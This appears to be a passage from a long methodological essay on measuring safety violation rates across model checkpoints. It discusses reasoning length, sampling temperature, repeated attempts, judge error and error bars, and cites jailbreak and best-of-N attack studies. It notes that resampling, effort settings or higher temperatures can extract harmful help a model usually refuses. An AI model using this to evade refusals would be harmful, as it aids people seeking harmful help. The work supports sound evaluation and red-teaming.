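Another option is to run each model with its provider's default settings. This shows what ordinary users get if they change nothing, but it mixes the effects of training with product decisions. Providers can change the default effort level and whether a model reasons at all. If a request doesn't mention reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers directly, while Claude Sonnet 5 reasons by default. If the two models had different violation rates at their defaults, the cause could be the new weights, the reasoning or both.

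Results at the default effort level also give little information about people who change it. Someone looking for harmful help can choose the level at which the model refuses least. A checkpoint saved halfway through training has no deployed default, so the evaluator has to choose one.

### Whole curves

The evaluator can measure the violation rate at several lengths and draw a curve for each checkpoint. If one curve is lower everywhere, that checkpoint is safer throughout the tested range. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on length, which cannot be seen from a single score. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) does part of this for accuracy. It relates the accuracy of 19 models to the number of arithmetic operations they use, and it treats the low, medium and high modes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models as separate entries.

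Curves are the most informative of these options, but they can give lengths that nobody will use as much prominence as the one everybody will use. Their shape also depends on how the evaluator obtained the different lengths. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested one model on 30 competition mathematics problems. When they made the model reason for longer, its accuracy rose. When they instead resampled each answer until it fell under a length limit, accuracy fell as they loosened the limit. They suspect that the model had mostly started on the right track in the short answers. The tightest limit, 3,500 tokens, took an average of 655 attempts per answer, so the answers that passed were far from typical.

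Safety evaluations have the same problem. If an evaluator compares only outputs of the later checkpoint that happen to be about 800 tokens long, the sample will probably contain too many easy refusals.

### Is reasoning length a condition or a behaviour?

People who insist on equal lengths usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. A difference between two checkpoints counts as a difference in disposition only if the inference conditions were equal.
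2. Reasoning length is an inference condition.
3. So a difference counts as dispositional only if the reasoning lengths were equal.

The first premise is hard to reject. If one checkpoint runs at temperature 0.5 and the other at 1.0, or if a length cap truncates only one checkpoint's outputs, the evaluator has treated the two differently and can't attribute all of the result to the weights.

The argument's second premise is wrong, or at least too hasty. A limit on reasoning is a test condition because the evaluator sets it, but the length a model reaches without a limit is part of its behavior, just as refusing is. Reinforcement learning for capability often changes this length. If the later checkpoint has learned to reason for 3,000 tokens and catches more harmful requests as a result, matching the lengths removes part of the effect the evaluator set out to measure.

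Suppose a driving course teaches people to slow down at junctions. If we compared the crash rates of trained and untrained drivers at the same speed, the course would look useless, because slowing down is what it teaches. That comparison would still show whether the course also taught people to steer better.

The second premise can be reasonably defended, because other people can also control reasoning length, unlike most behaviours. If the earlier checkpoint would become just as safe when told to reason for 3,000 tokens, the training wasn't needed to get the improvement. And if a company later limits reasoning to save money, the improvement will disappear. In these cases length acts as a condition, and it makes sense to ask what training changed apart from length.

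So the disagreement depends largely on who will set the length when people use the model. If the model sets it, its natural length is part of its disposition, but if a developer or user does, the evaluator needs to know how the model behaves at the length they choose.

### The total effect and the effect at a fixed length

Both comparisons are legitimate. The *total effect* of training is the change in the violation rate when each checkpoint reasons to its own natural length. The *effect at fixed length* is the change when both reason for the same length. The difference between these effects is the part of the total that comes from reasoning for longer.

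Suppose the violation rate is 18% before training. After training it is 12% at the new natural length of 3,000 tokens, but 20% when the evaluator holds the later checkpoint to the old length of 800. Let $V_0$ and $V_1$ be the violation rates of the earlier and later checkpoints, as functions of reasoning length. Then

$$V_1(3000) - V_0(800) = \big[V_1(800) - V_0(800)\big] + \big[V_1(3000) - V_1(800)\big]$$

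The total effect of −6 percentage points is the sum of +2 points at fixed length and −8 points from longer reasoning. Training would then have made the model safer overall but less safe for the same amount of reasoning.

The split depends on which length the evaluator holds fixed. Suppose the evaluator also makes the earlier checkpoint reason for 3,000 tokens and gets a violation rate of 17%.

| | 800 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
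|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 18% | 17% |
| Later checkpoint | 20% | 12% |
| Effect of training at this length | +2 points | −5 points |

At the new length, training accounts for −5 points and longer reasoning for only −1. The total is still −6, but the effect of training at fixed length has changed sign. In this example, the model learned to use long reasoning during training, so the earlier checkpoint gains little from extra tokens. Reporting only the +2 would be misleading, as would describing the −8 as an improvement that more compute alone could have produced.

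Fixing the length involves another choice. The evaluator could stop every trace at 800 tokens, or stop each one where the earlier checkpoint stopped on the same prompt. If the earlier checkpoint used 300 tokens on plain requests and 2,000 on disguised ones, the two methods would interrupt the later checkpoint at quite different points. The second method seems closer to holding the old behaviour fixed.

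*Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, 2025) splits capability gains in this way. Toby Ord took Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the model after reinforcement learning and assumed that Anthropic had trained it from the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5. He drew a trend line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different output lengths and used it to estimate the model's score at the older model's output length. The gain at fixed length is that estimate minus the older model's score.

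| Test | Gain at the old length | Gain from longer outputs | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 34 points |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 24 points |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 49 points |

On these numbers, most of the improvement came with longer outputs. Ord notes that if Anthropic started from a better model than the older Sonnet, the gain from reinforcement learning at fixed length would be even smaller. But he holds the length at its old value, which corresponds to the +2 in the illustration. He also writes that training taught the model to make productive use of reasoning up to 30 times as long. If we measured the effect of training at the new length instead, we might attribute much more of the gain to it, but we would have to force the older model to write 30 times as much.

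Ord's analysis also shows that switching reasoning off is a poor way to equalize output lengths. Two researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute, had used Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning mode off to estimate the effect of training without extra length, and concluded that training and longer reasoning each supplied about half of the gain. But even with reasoning mode off, the model worked through problems in its visible answers, which were about twice as long as the older model's.

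A newer model sometimes needs fewer tokens than an older one to reach the same score. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at high effort to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 matched that score at low effort with about 5 million. If training shortens a model's reasoning, an evaluator who wants the later checkpoint to use as many tokens as the earlier one has to make it continue after it has finished, which creates other problems.

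### How to control the length

The 20% in the illustration was measured on a model under an intervention, so its reliability depends on that intervention. A plain token cap is the worst choice, because it leaves the evaluator with missing answers. Skywork AI's *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) shows how large this problem can be. The researchers tested their model, which answers questions about images, on MMMU, a set of university-level questions, under different limits on the number of tokens generated.

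| Setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 68.9% |
| Reasoning, at most 1,024 tokens | 61.6% |
| Reasoning, at most about 2,000 tokens | 67.7% |
| Reasoning, at most about 4,000 tokens | 72.3% |
| Reasoning, at most about 8,000 tokens | 75.2% |
| Reasoning, at most about 16,000 tokens | 76.0% |

With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model did worse than with no reasoning. Its responses averaged 1,272 tokens without a tight limit, but accuracy kept rising as the limit increased to 16,000, which suggests that some questions needed many thousands. The report doesn't give truncation rates, but most likely many outputs stopped before the answer and were counted as wrong.

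Another result in the same report supports this. The researchers banned words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", which models often write when they reconsider something. Responses then averaged 1,040 tokens and accuracy was 74.1%. A model that finishes in about a thousand tokens is evidently very different from one that is cut off at that length. An evaluator who caps a later checkpoint far below its natural length may be measuring mostly the effect of the interruption.

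#### Effort settings and instructions

Effort settings let a model finish on its own, and they are often the only control commercial providers offer. The evaluator can run both checkpoints at every level, record the number of reasoning tokens, and compare the levels where the counts are closest, even if that means comparing "medium" on one checkpoint with "high" on the other.

Asking for a length in the prompt works less well. Muennighoff and colleagues found that their model couldn't reliably count its own tokens, and it kept to the requested maximum in only two of five test runs. When they asked for a number of reasoning steps instead, the model wrote longer steps if asked for fewer and shorter steps if asked for more, so the total length hardly changed.

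#### Budget forcing

Budget forcing gives exact control over reasoning length if the evaluator can intervene while an open-weight model is generating text. In the original version by Muennighoff and colleagues, the software shortens the reasoning by inserting the marker that ends the trace, optionally followed by "Final Answer:". To lengthen the reasoning, it blocks that marker and adds "Wait" in its place. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes combining the two methods to hold every trace to an exact length.

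In *s1*, forced extension raised the model's score on the 30 competition problems from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems, before the improvement levelled off. Blocking the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. The added word also mattered. On 198 science questions, the model scored 57.6% without extension, 55.1% when the researchers blocked the marker twice and added nothing, and 59.6% when they added "Wait". These differences amount to only a few questions, but *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found something similar. It replaced "Wait" with an artificial token trained for the purpose, and the gains were larger on the tests where "Wait" already helped. The effect of extending a model's reasoning therefore depends partly on how the evaluator extends it.

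None of these insertions is clearly neutral, which is a problem for safety evaluations. Inserting "Wait" into a model's reasoning just after it has decided to refuse or comply might make it reconsider. The "Final Answer:" that Wu and colleagues added when they closed a trace carries the same risk as the "Answer:" prompt discussed earlier. It could have shifted the refusal rate by a similar amount at every reasoning budget, so their flat results don't rule this out.

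An evaluator can check the later checkpoint's violation rate by shortening its traces to 800 tokens in two ways, once by cutting them off and once by lowering the effort setting so that the model stops there by itself. If both methods give a rate of about 20%, that figure is fairly believable. If cutting gives 20% but the lower setting gives 13%, the forced stop probably caused much of the apparent harm.

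#### Training a model to obey a length

Balaji and colleagues used a more drastic method. They further trained L1, a family of small models that other researchers had trained to reason for a requested number of tokens. They added the instruction "Think for *n* tokens" to each prompt in a set of safety training examples, picking *n* at random between 0 and 4,000. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that combined a safety score from a classifier, Llama Guard 3, with a penalty for missing the requested length.

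They tested the trained models on 60 jailbreak prompts at target lengths of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens, with a temperature of zero. The trained models were safer than the original L1 and became safer as they reasoned for longer. This is some evidence that longer reasoning can help a model that has learned to reason about safety. However, the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the same classifier supplied the training reward and scored the test.

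The method is flawed for comparing checkpoints because it changes the weights. If an evaluator trains the later checkpoint to reason for 800 tokens and then measures its violation rate, the result describes a third checkpoint. Here the extra training also rewarded safety directly, so the results can't show how the original model would have behaved at each length. Rewarding length alone would reduce this problem, but it could still change which parts of the reasoning the model drops, including the parts where it considers harm. The method makes more sense for a developer who plans to release the length-controlled model.

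### Which comparison to use

An evaluator who wants to know how training changed the violation rate should start by measuring the total effect. To do this, the evaluator lets both checkpoints reason to their natural lengths, with the same prompts, judge and sampling settings, under a cap high enough for nearly every output to finish. In the illustration, the rate falls from 18% to 12%, and this counts as an effect of training even if training lowered the rate by making the model reason for longer.

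A claim about *how* training had this effect needs more evidence, including comparisons at fixed length. This applies to claims that the later checkpoint has become more willing to help with harmful requests, or that it only looks safer because its reasoning is longer. Curves that cover both checkpoints' natural lengths are best. If those take too much compute, the minimum is the four numbers in the table above and the method used to control the length.

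To compare the risks from two deployed models, an evaluator should test each with its product's actual settings, including the default effort and the cap, even if these differ between the models. The evaluator should also test the other settings that users can select, because people who want harmful help will look for the one with the weakest safeguards. These people can also repeat a request many times, which adds risk that measures of compute per output don't capture.

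If the two natural lengths are close, the total effect and the effect at fixed length will usually be close too, and reporting the total effect is enough. Evaluators should report both when the lengths differ substantially, especially when the two effects have opposite signs. A developer who saw only the fall from 18% to 12% might release the later checkpoint and then lower its default effort to save money. If that brought the reasoning back to about 800 tokens, the violation rate could rise to 20%, higher than before the training.

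## How temperature and repeated attempts change the result

A model may refuse a harmful request once and help with it the next time, even if its weights, token cap and reasoning budget stay the same. The temperature affects how often this happens, and the evaluator is more likely to see it if they send each request more times. Either choice can change how two checkpoints compare.

### What greedy decoding leaves out

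At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely next token. Evaluators like this method, *greedy decoding*, because it takes only one output per prompt and should give the same output every time. *Sampling* at a temperature of 1 instead draws each token at random from the model's unchanged probabilities, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

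Greedy decoding produces only one of the model's possible outputs, so measuring how often each kind of outcome occurs requires repeated sampling. In the earlier three-token illustration, the answer opened with "Sorry" 66.5% of the time and with "Sure" 9.0% of the time at a temperature of 1. Under greedy decoding it would always open with "Sorry", so an evaluator could repeat the test a thousand times without seeing the compliant opening that a user at a temperature of 1 would see about once in eleven attempts.

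Greedy decoding can give a refusal even when compliant openings are more likely in total. Suppose that "Sorry" has a probability of 40% and six compliant openings have 10% each (these numbers, like those in the section's other examples, are invented). Greedy decoding gives a refusal, but sampling at a temperature of 1 gives a compliant opening 60% of the time.

Greedy decoding can also exaggerate a small change. If training raises the probability of a compliant opening from 49% to 51% and the only alternative is a refusal, the greedy result switches from refusal to compliance, while the sampled compliance rate rises by two percentage points.

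One unlikely token can greatly change the rest of a response because every later token depends on it. *Leak@$k$* (2025) shows this for unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget particular information. Once sampling produced the first token of a sensitive answer, the model assigned much higher probabilities to the tokens that followed. Sampling an unlikely "Sure" in response to a harmful request could similarly make the rest of a compliant answer more likely.

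Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, compared greedy decoding with repeated sampling. They sampled 1,024 answers to a harmful request from each of three small, older models. For all three, the samples were more toxic on average than the greedy answer. In their unlearning tests, some pairs of unlearning methods had identical greedy scores but clearly different distributions of sampled answers, as did some pairs of checkpoints.

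Greedy decoding isn't perfectly repeatable either. Graphics processors round calculations slightly differently depending on how the server groups requests, which can change the chosen token when two are almost tied. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reran four models with greedy decoding on 6,596 versions of school mathematics questions. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes changed, about equally in both directions. Verma found that changing only the software component that computes attention altered the generated text for 39% to 55% of prompts. Most of these differences probably won't change a safety judge's verdict, but some will.

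### How often the label changes

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how much random sampling affects refusals. The study used 876 harmful prompts and four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

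Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 answers. The table gives this share, the *flip rate*, for the five answers at each temperature and for all 20 together.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
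| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

Higher temperatures generally made the labels less stable, but the size of the effect varied by model. Qwen3-8B had the highest flip rate at a temperature of 0, and Llama had the highest at 1.0. An evaluator who tested at only one temperature could therefore have judged either model to be the less consistent of the two.

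A flip rate of 25% doesn't mean that a quarter of the labels are wrong. The error in the violation rate can also be smaller than that, because flips in opposite directions partly cancel out in an average. The flip rate rises with the number of answers per prompt. If a model complies with a prompt 5% of the time and otherwise refuses, the chance of seeing both labels is about 23% with five answers and 64% with 20. The flip rate also depends on how answers are labelled. When Larsen merged partial help with refusals, the average flip rate across the models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

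Some kinds of request were unstable much more often than others. Larsen called a prompt unstable if its most common label applied to fewer than 16 of the 20 answers. By this standard, 89.3% of the copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. The share of copyright requests in a prompt set could therefore greatly affect how stable a model looks.

#### How much of this comes from the judge

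Some of the flips come from the judge. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same greedy answer all five times on 154 prompts, but the judge labeled the identical answers inconsistently on nine of them. So at least nine of that model's 81 flips at a temperature of 0 were judge noise. The true number is probably higher, because this check can't detect judge errors when the answers differ. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0. A temperature of 0 would have been better, because random variation in the judge doesn't reflect the tested model's behavior.

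A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with Claude on 89.1% of the answers that both labelled. When Larsen kept only the answers they agreed on, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This suggests much of the instability is real, though the filter may also have removed some borderline cases.

Larsen's 512-token cap may also have distorted the results for Qwen3-8B. Larsen used each model's default chat template, and Qwen3-8B reasons by default, according to Qwen's *Quickstart*, the developer's guide to these models. If Larsen didn't switch reasoning off, many of the model's outputs may have reached the cap before the answer, leaving the judge to label unfinished reasoning. That could partly explain why Qwen3-8B had the highest refusal rate of the four models, 92.5%.

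#### Why the hottest setting looked safest

The compliance rate was lowest (3.0%) at a temperature of 1.0, even though the labels were least stable there. Larsen suggests that the models may have written less coherent answers that failed to engage with the request. This is plausible, but the judge had no label for incoherent text, so the data can't confirm it. If the explanation is right, these models became less competent at high temperatures rather than more careful, and a stronger model that stays coherent at 1.0 might not show the same drop in compliance.

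#### What one sample can tell

Larsen also tested how often a single answer's label matches the most common label for the same prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, it matched the most common of the 20 labels 92.5% of the time. When the comparison used only the five answers at a single temperature, agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0.

These figures somewhat overstate how reliable a single answer is, because that answer is also counted when determining the most common label. The 98.7% measures only how consistent greedy decoding is across repeated attempts, not how well a greedy answer predicts what a user will get at a temperature of 1.0.

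The most common label is also the wrong thing to measure for some safety questions. If a model refuses a request 18 times and complies twice, its most common label is "refusal", and this test counts the two harmful answers as mistakes, even though they are accurate evidence of a 10% violation rate on that prompt. An evaluator who wants the violation rate should average all the labels instead of using the most common one.

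### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

The average over all outputs describes what happens when people ask once. Someone determined to get harmful help can keep asking, so evaluators also use the *any-of-k rate*, the share of prompts for which at least one of *k* sampled outputs is harmful.

For a single prompt, the expected value is easy to work out. If each attempt has a probability *p* of producing a harmful output, it fails to do so with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The probability of at least one harmful output therefore has the same form as the earlier formula for unsafe content in a long trace:

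$$1-(1-p)^k$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 1%. The chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%, because 0.99 to the power of 90 is about 0.40, even though the chance on each attempt stays at 1%.

The formula assumes that the result of each attempt doesn't depend on the earlier ones. This holds when someone resends the same request in a new conversation, but not when an attacker rewrites the request after each refusal.

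Researchers also use the name "attack success rate" for this measure. Nguyen and colleagues count a request as a success if any of the allowed responses passes, whereas Ri and colleagues calculate the rate per output. A reader comparing an attack success rate of 5% in one paper with 50% in another needs to check each paper's definition and how many attempts it allowed.

### Why the formula fails for a whole set of prompts

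Putting the average violation rate into the formula gives the correct any-of-k rate for a whole prompt set only if every prompt has the same *p*. The table shows three sets of 100 prompts with the same average.

| How the violations are spread | Average per output | Any-of-90 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt gets a harmful answer 1% of the time | 1% | 60% |
| 10 prompts get one 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 10% |
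| 1 prompt gets one every time, the rest never | 1% | 1% |

Once a prompt has produced one harmful output, further harmful outputs don't count. Concentrating the violations on a few prompts therefore lowers the any-of-k rate. With a separate probability $p_i$ for each of *n* prompts, the expected rate is

$$A_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

and putting the average probability into the simple formula can only give the same result or a higher one.

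In Larsen's data, roughly 6% of the answers across the four models complied. From that rate, the simple formula would predict at least one compliant answer in 20 for about 72% of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, but only 454 of them, or 13%, had one or more. Most prompts seem to have had almost no chance of a compliant answer, while a few had a high chance. The 20 answers came from four temperatures, which departs slightly from the formula's assumptions but can't explain a gap this large.

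Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same distinction in data from jailbreak attempts on leading models of the time. For each prompt, the success rate followed the simple formula. The average over all 159 prompts usually rose much more slowly, because some prompts had such a low *p* that they kept failing over many attempts. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every prompt eventually succeeded against it, so no group of prompts with very low *p* slowed the average.

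#### Predicting more attempts than the evaluator made

Estimating each prompt's *p* separately avoids the error from averaging but introduces another when the evaluator has only a few samples. Suppose a prompt has a true *p* of 0.2%. There is an 82% chance that 100 attempts will produce no harmful output, in which case the evaluator will estimate *p* as zero. The formula will then give a zero probability of any harmful output in 1,000 attempts, although the true probability is 86%.

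Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this error in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They used 100 attempts per prompt to predict the any-of-1,000 rate for 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. Putting each prompt's observed rate into the formula gave predictions that were off by an average of 12.0 percentage points, and were usually too low.

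Their own method assumes that the probabilities vary across prompts according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large *k*, the share of prompts that have still not produced a harmful output is then approximately

$$1-A_k \approx C\,k^{-\alpha}$$

where *C* and α are constants estimated from the data. If α is 0.5, for example, quadrupling the number of attempts halves the share of prompts that hold out. This method reduced the average error to 1.7 points. It is still an extrapolation, and the constants apply only to the prompts, attack, model and judge that produced the data.

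#### When the two measures disagree

Feng and colleagues also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another on a single attempt but more successful by 15 attempts. The ranking of two checkpoints can reverse in the same way. Suppose the earlier checkpoint always complies with 5 of 100 prompts and never with the other 95, while the later one complies with every prompt 1% of the time. On a single attempt, the earlier checkpoint complies with 5% of prompts and the later one with 1% on average. After six independent attempts per prompt, the later checkpoint has complied at least once with about 5.9% of prompts on average, while the earlier one is still at 5%.

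| | Average per output | Any-of-50 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 5% | 5% |
| Later checkpoint | 1% | about 40% |

Training has cut the average violation rate by four fifths, but someone willing to ask 50 times can now get help with far more kinds of request. The average matters more for ordinary users who ask once, and for the total number of harmful answers the model produces. The any-of-k rate matters more when one success is enough to do damage and trying again takes little effort, a risk that a developer who sees only the average would miss.

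### Repeated attempts also repeat the judge's mistakes

Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly labels a random 1% of its outputs harmful. The measured average violation rate is then 1%, a fairly small error, but the any-of-100 rate is 63%. Evaluators who report an any-of-k rate need a much more accurate judge, because one false alarm in k attempts counts as a successful attack.

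Nguyen and colleagues show how far judges can disagree on this measure. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an old and small model, 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8, without changing the wording. They chose that temperature because it is the default in Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. The share of requests with at least one success depended on the judge:

| Judge | One attempt | 100 attempts |
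|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with written criteria | 0% | 50% |

The 100% figure means only that every request received at least one answer containing none of the listed refusal phrases. Some of those answers were incoherent text that included words from the request. An informal manual review using subjective criteria put the success rate at about 42%, close to the Qwen3-30B judge's figure.

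Even the lower figures suggest that a model can refuse a request once and still have a real chance of giving harmful help on another attempt. But readers can't use them to calculate the violation rate per output. A rate of 50% after 100 attempts could mean that every request had about a 0.7% chance of a harmful answer on each attempt, or that half of the requests had a higher chance and the rest almost none. To distinguish these cases, the researchers would need to report how many of the 100 answers to each request were harmful.

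The number of attempts can also change a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks, rewriting and DeepInception, against another small model, Vicuna-7B. When rewriting had five searches of up to five rounds each and DeepInception had one response, rewriting succeeded on 64% of the requests and DeepInception on 32%. When the researchers cut rewriting to one search and gave DeepInception five responses, rewriting succeeded on 16% and DeepInception on 66%. Rewriting lost starting points as well as responses, so it's unclear how much of the reversal came from the number of attempts alone.

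Nguyen and colleagues credit Huang, Gupta and colleagues with showing in 2023 that generation settings can expose vulnerabilities in open-weight models.

### Why reasoning models need some randomness

With greedy decoding, reasoning models can also get stuck repeating themselves. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested nine open-weight reasoning models on competition mathematics. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of about 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. All nine models looped at low temperatures, and looping became less common as the temperature rose.

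With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on outputs from the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B looped in 4%. Harder problems also caused more loops. Pipis and colleagues suggest that when the right next step is hard to learn, a model may put more probability on an easy step, such as restating a fact. Greedy decoding then picks the easy step repeatedly, whereas sampling will sometimes pick another.

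*Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) notes that these loops usually end at the token cap, so they add to the truncation discussed earlier. If two checkpoints loop at different rates at a shared temperature of 0, one will have more truncated outputs than the other. However, the experiments used mathematics, and models may rarely loop on plainly harmful requests that they refuse after a short trace.

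Developers' own documents support the concern. Qwen tells users not to use greedy decoding when Qwen3 is reasoning, because it can cause "endless repetitions", and recommends a temperature of 0.6. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* recommends keeping the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that greedy decoding caused more repetition and large differences between checkpoints. DeepSeek instead sampled at 0.6 and averaged over usually 4 to 64 responses per question.

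With a reasoning model, greedy decoding can add differences that users at the recommended temperature would rarely see, even if the evaluator chose it to remove randomness from the comparison.

### Choosing a temperature for two checkpoints

#### One shared temperature

Evaluators usually run both checkpoints at the same temperature to treat them identically. If users will also run both at that temperature, the difference between the scores shows how training changed what users get.

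Two models sampled at the same temperature may still not produce equally varied outputs, because reinforcement learning can concentrate a model's probability on fewer outputs. The evaluator has to measure whether a particular training run does this to answers to harmful requests.

In the three-token illustration, doubling the gaps between the logits lowers the probability of "Sure" at a temperature of 1 from 9.0% to 1.6%. If that opening always leads to harmful help and the others never do, the chance of getting harmful help at least once in 20 attempts at this prompt falls from about 85% to about 27%. Greedy decoding gives a refusal in both cases, so it would not show the change. At a temperature of 2, the model with doubled gaps would open with "Sure" 9.0% of the time, so anyone who can set the temperature can undo the improvement.

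Lowering the temperature can make a model comply more often on prompts where "Sure" was already the most likely opening. Across many prompts, these increases could cancel out the decreases on other prompts, leaving the average violation rate unchanged. The any-of-k rate, which is the share of prompts with at least one violation in k attempts, would still fall because the model now gives nearly the same response to each prompt every time.

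An evaluator could raise the later checkpoint's temperature until its outputs vary as much as the earlier one's. Like matching reasoning lengths, this can help explain why the score changed, but it removes part of the effect of training.

#### Each model's recommended temperature

Using each developer's recommended temperature has the same strengths and weaknesses as using each model's default effort. It also avoids testing a model at a temperature where it loops or writes nonsense.

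The result depends on the top-p filter as well as the temperature. Qwen recommends a top-p of 0.95 for Qwen3 with reasoning on and 0.8 with it off. At a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.8 would remove "Sure" from the three-token example, so no number of attempts would produce that opening.

Recommended settings can also be unclear. The model card for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gives different sampling settings in two sections, as PhilippeEiffel pointed out on Hugging Face in *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*. The temperature recommended for the final model may also not suit a checkpoint from the middle of training. DeepSeek sampled at a temperature of 1 in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning but lowered it to 0.7 in the second, because higher temperatures produced incoherent text.

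#### Several temperatures

The evaluator can also test both checkpoints at several temperatures, such as 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0. As with curves over reasoning length, the ranking is reliable within the tested range only if it is the same at every temperature tested. Judges should be able to label answers as incoherent in these tests, so that a model doesn't look safer just because its output is garbled.

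Testing several temperatures requires more outputs, which might be better used to test more prompts or to take more samples at the temperature people will use. It is most useful for open-weight models, whose users can choose any temperature, but it isn't always possible with commercial models. For example, Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts a temperature in a request but ignores it, so an evaluator could record results for three temperatures after testing only one.

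A sensible main test of two checkpoints from the same training run uses the same nonzero temperature and the same top-p for both. The best temperature is the one planned for deployment or, if there is no plan, the one recommended for the final model. Greedy decoding can serve as an additional check. The evaluator should choose the temperature and the number of attempts before seeing the results, because anyone who tries five temperatures and four attempt counts can probably find a combination that makes the preferred checkpoint look safer.

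## How to estimate and report uncertainty across prompts, samples and training runs

Even if an evaluator fixes every setting in advance, repeating the evaluation will give a somewhat different score. Suppose the violation rate is 10% before training and 12% after. The numbers in this section's worked examples are invented. The rise could come from the choice of prompts, the judge, the hardware, or randomness in sampling or training. Each source casts doubt on a different conclusion.

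| What could have differed | How to measure its effect | What it casts doubt on |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts | Compare results from prompt to prompt | Whether the change holds for other requests of this kind |
| The sampled outputs | Send each prompt several times | Whether these two checkpoints differ on these prompts |
| The judge's labels | Compare them with human labels | Whether the outputs labelled harmful really are |
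| The hardware | Rerun an unchanged checkpoint | Whether the change is larger than a rerun would produce |
| The training run | Train again from the same start | Whether the training method caused the change, or only this run of it |

Repeated samples describe one checkpoint. Only repeated training runs can support a claim about a training method.

Papers often call all of these repetitions "seeds". *DERELAB* (2026), a reasoning test, reports highly reproducible scores across 20 seeds, but each seed selected different test questions. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), the 20 seeds were 20 rounds of sampling, and scores on small mathematics tests had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. In other papers, each seed is a separate training run. A claim that a result is "stable across seeds" therefore means little unless the reader knows what varied between seeds.

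Unlike the other sources of uncertainty, judge error doesn't shrink with more prompts or samples. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used a judge to estimate an average non-refusal rate of 52.8%, then lowered the estimate to 27.8% after checking the judge's labels by hand.

A bad judge can still measure the difference between two checkpoints fairly accurately if its error rates are the same for both. If a judge catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, a true rise from 10% to 12% appears as a rise from 13.5% to 15.2%, which is 1.7 points instead of 2. But training can change how the model writes, and this can change the judge's error rates. If the later checkpoint's longer answers raise the judge's false alarms from 5% to 8%, the measured rate rises by 2.7 points even if the true rate stays at 10%.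 Human labels for a sample of outputs from *each* checkpoint would reveal the change in the judge's errors.

### The error in one checkpoint's score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts in a test as a random draw from all the prompts that someone could have written. The variance of the average score over *n* prompts with *k* outputs each is then

$$\text{Var}(V) = \frac{B}{n} + \frac{W}{nk}$$

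*B*, the between-prompt variance, measures how much the violation rate differs between prompts. *W*, the within-prompt variance, measures how much the label varies when the model answers the same prompt again. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one.

Take 400 prompts with *B* = 0.06 and *W* = 0.03, which fits a violation rate of 10%. With one output per prompt, the standard error is

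$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06}{400}+\frac{0.03}{400}} = 0.015$$

or 1.5 percentage points. With ten outputs per prompt it is about 1.25 points. Ten times as much sampling reduces the error by only a sixth, because most of it comes from the choice of prompts.

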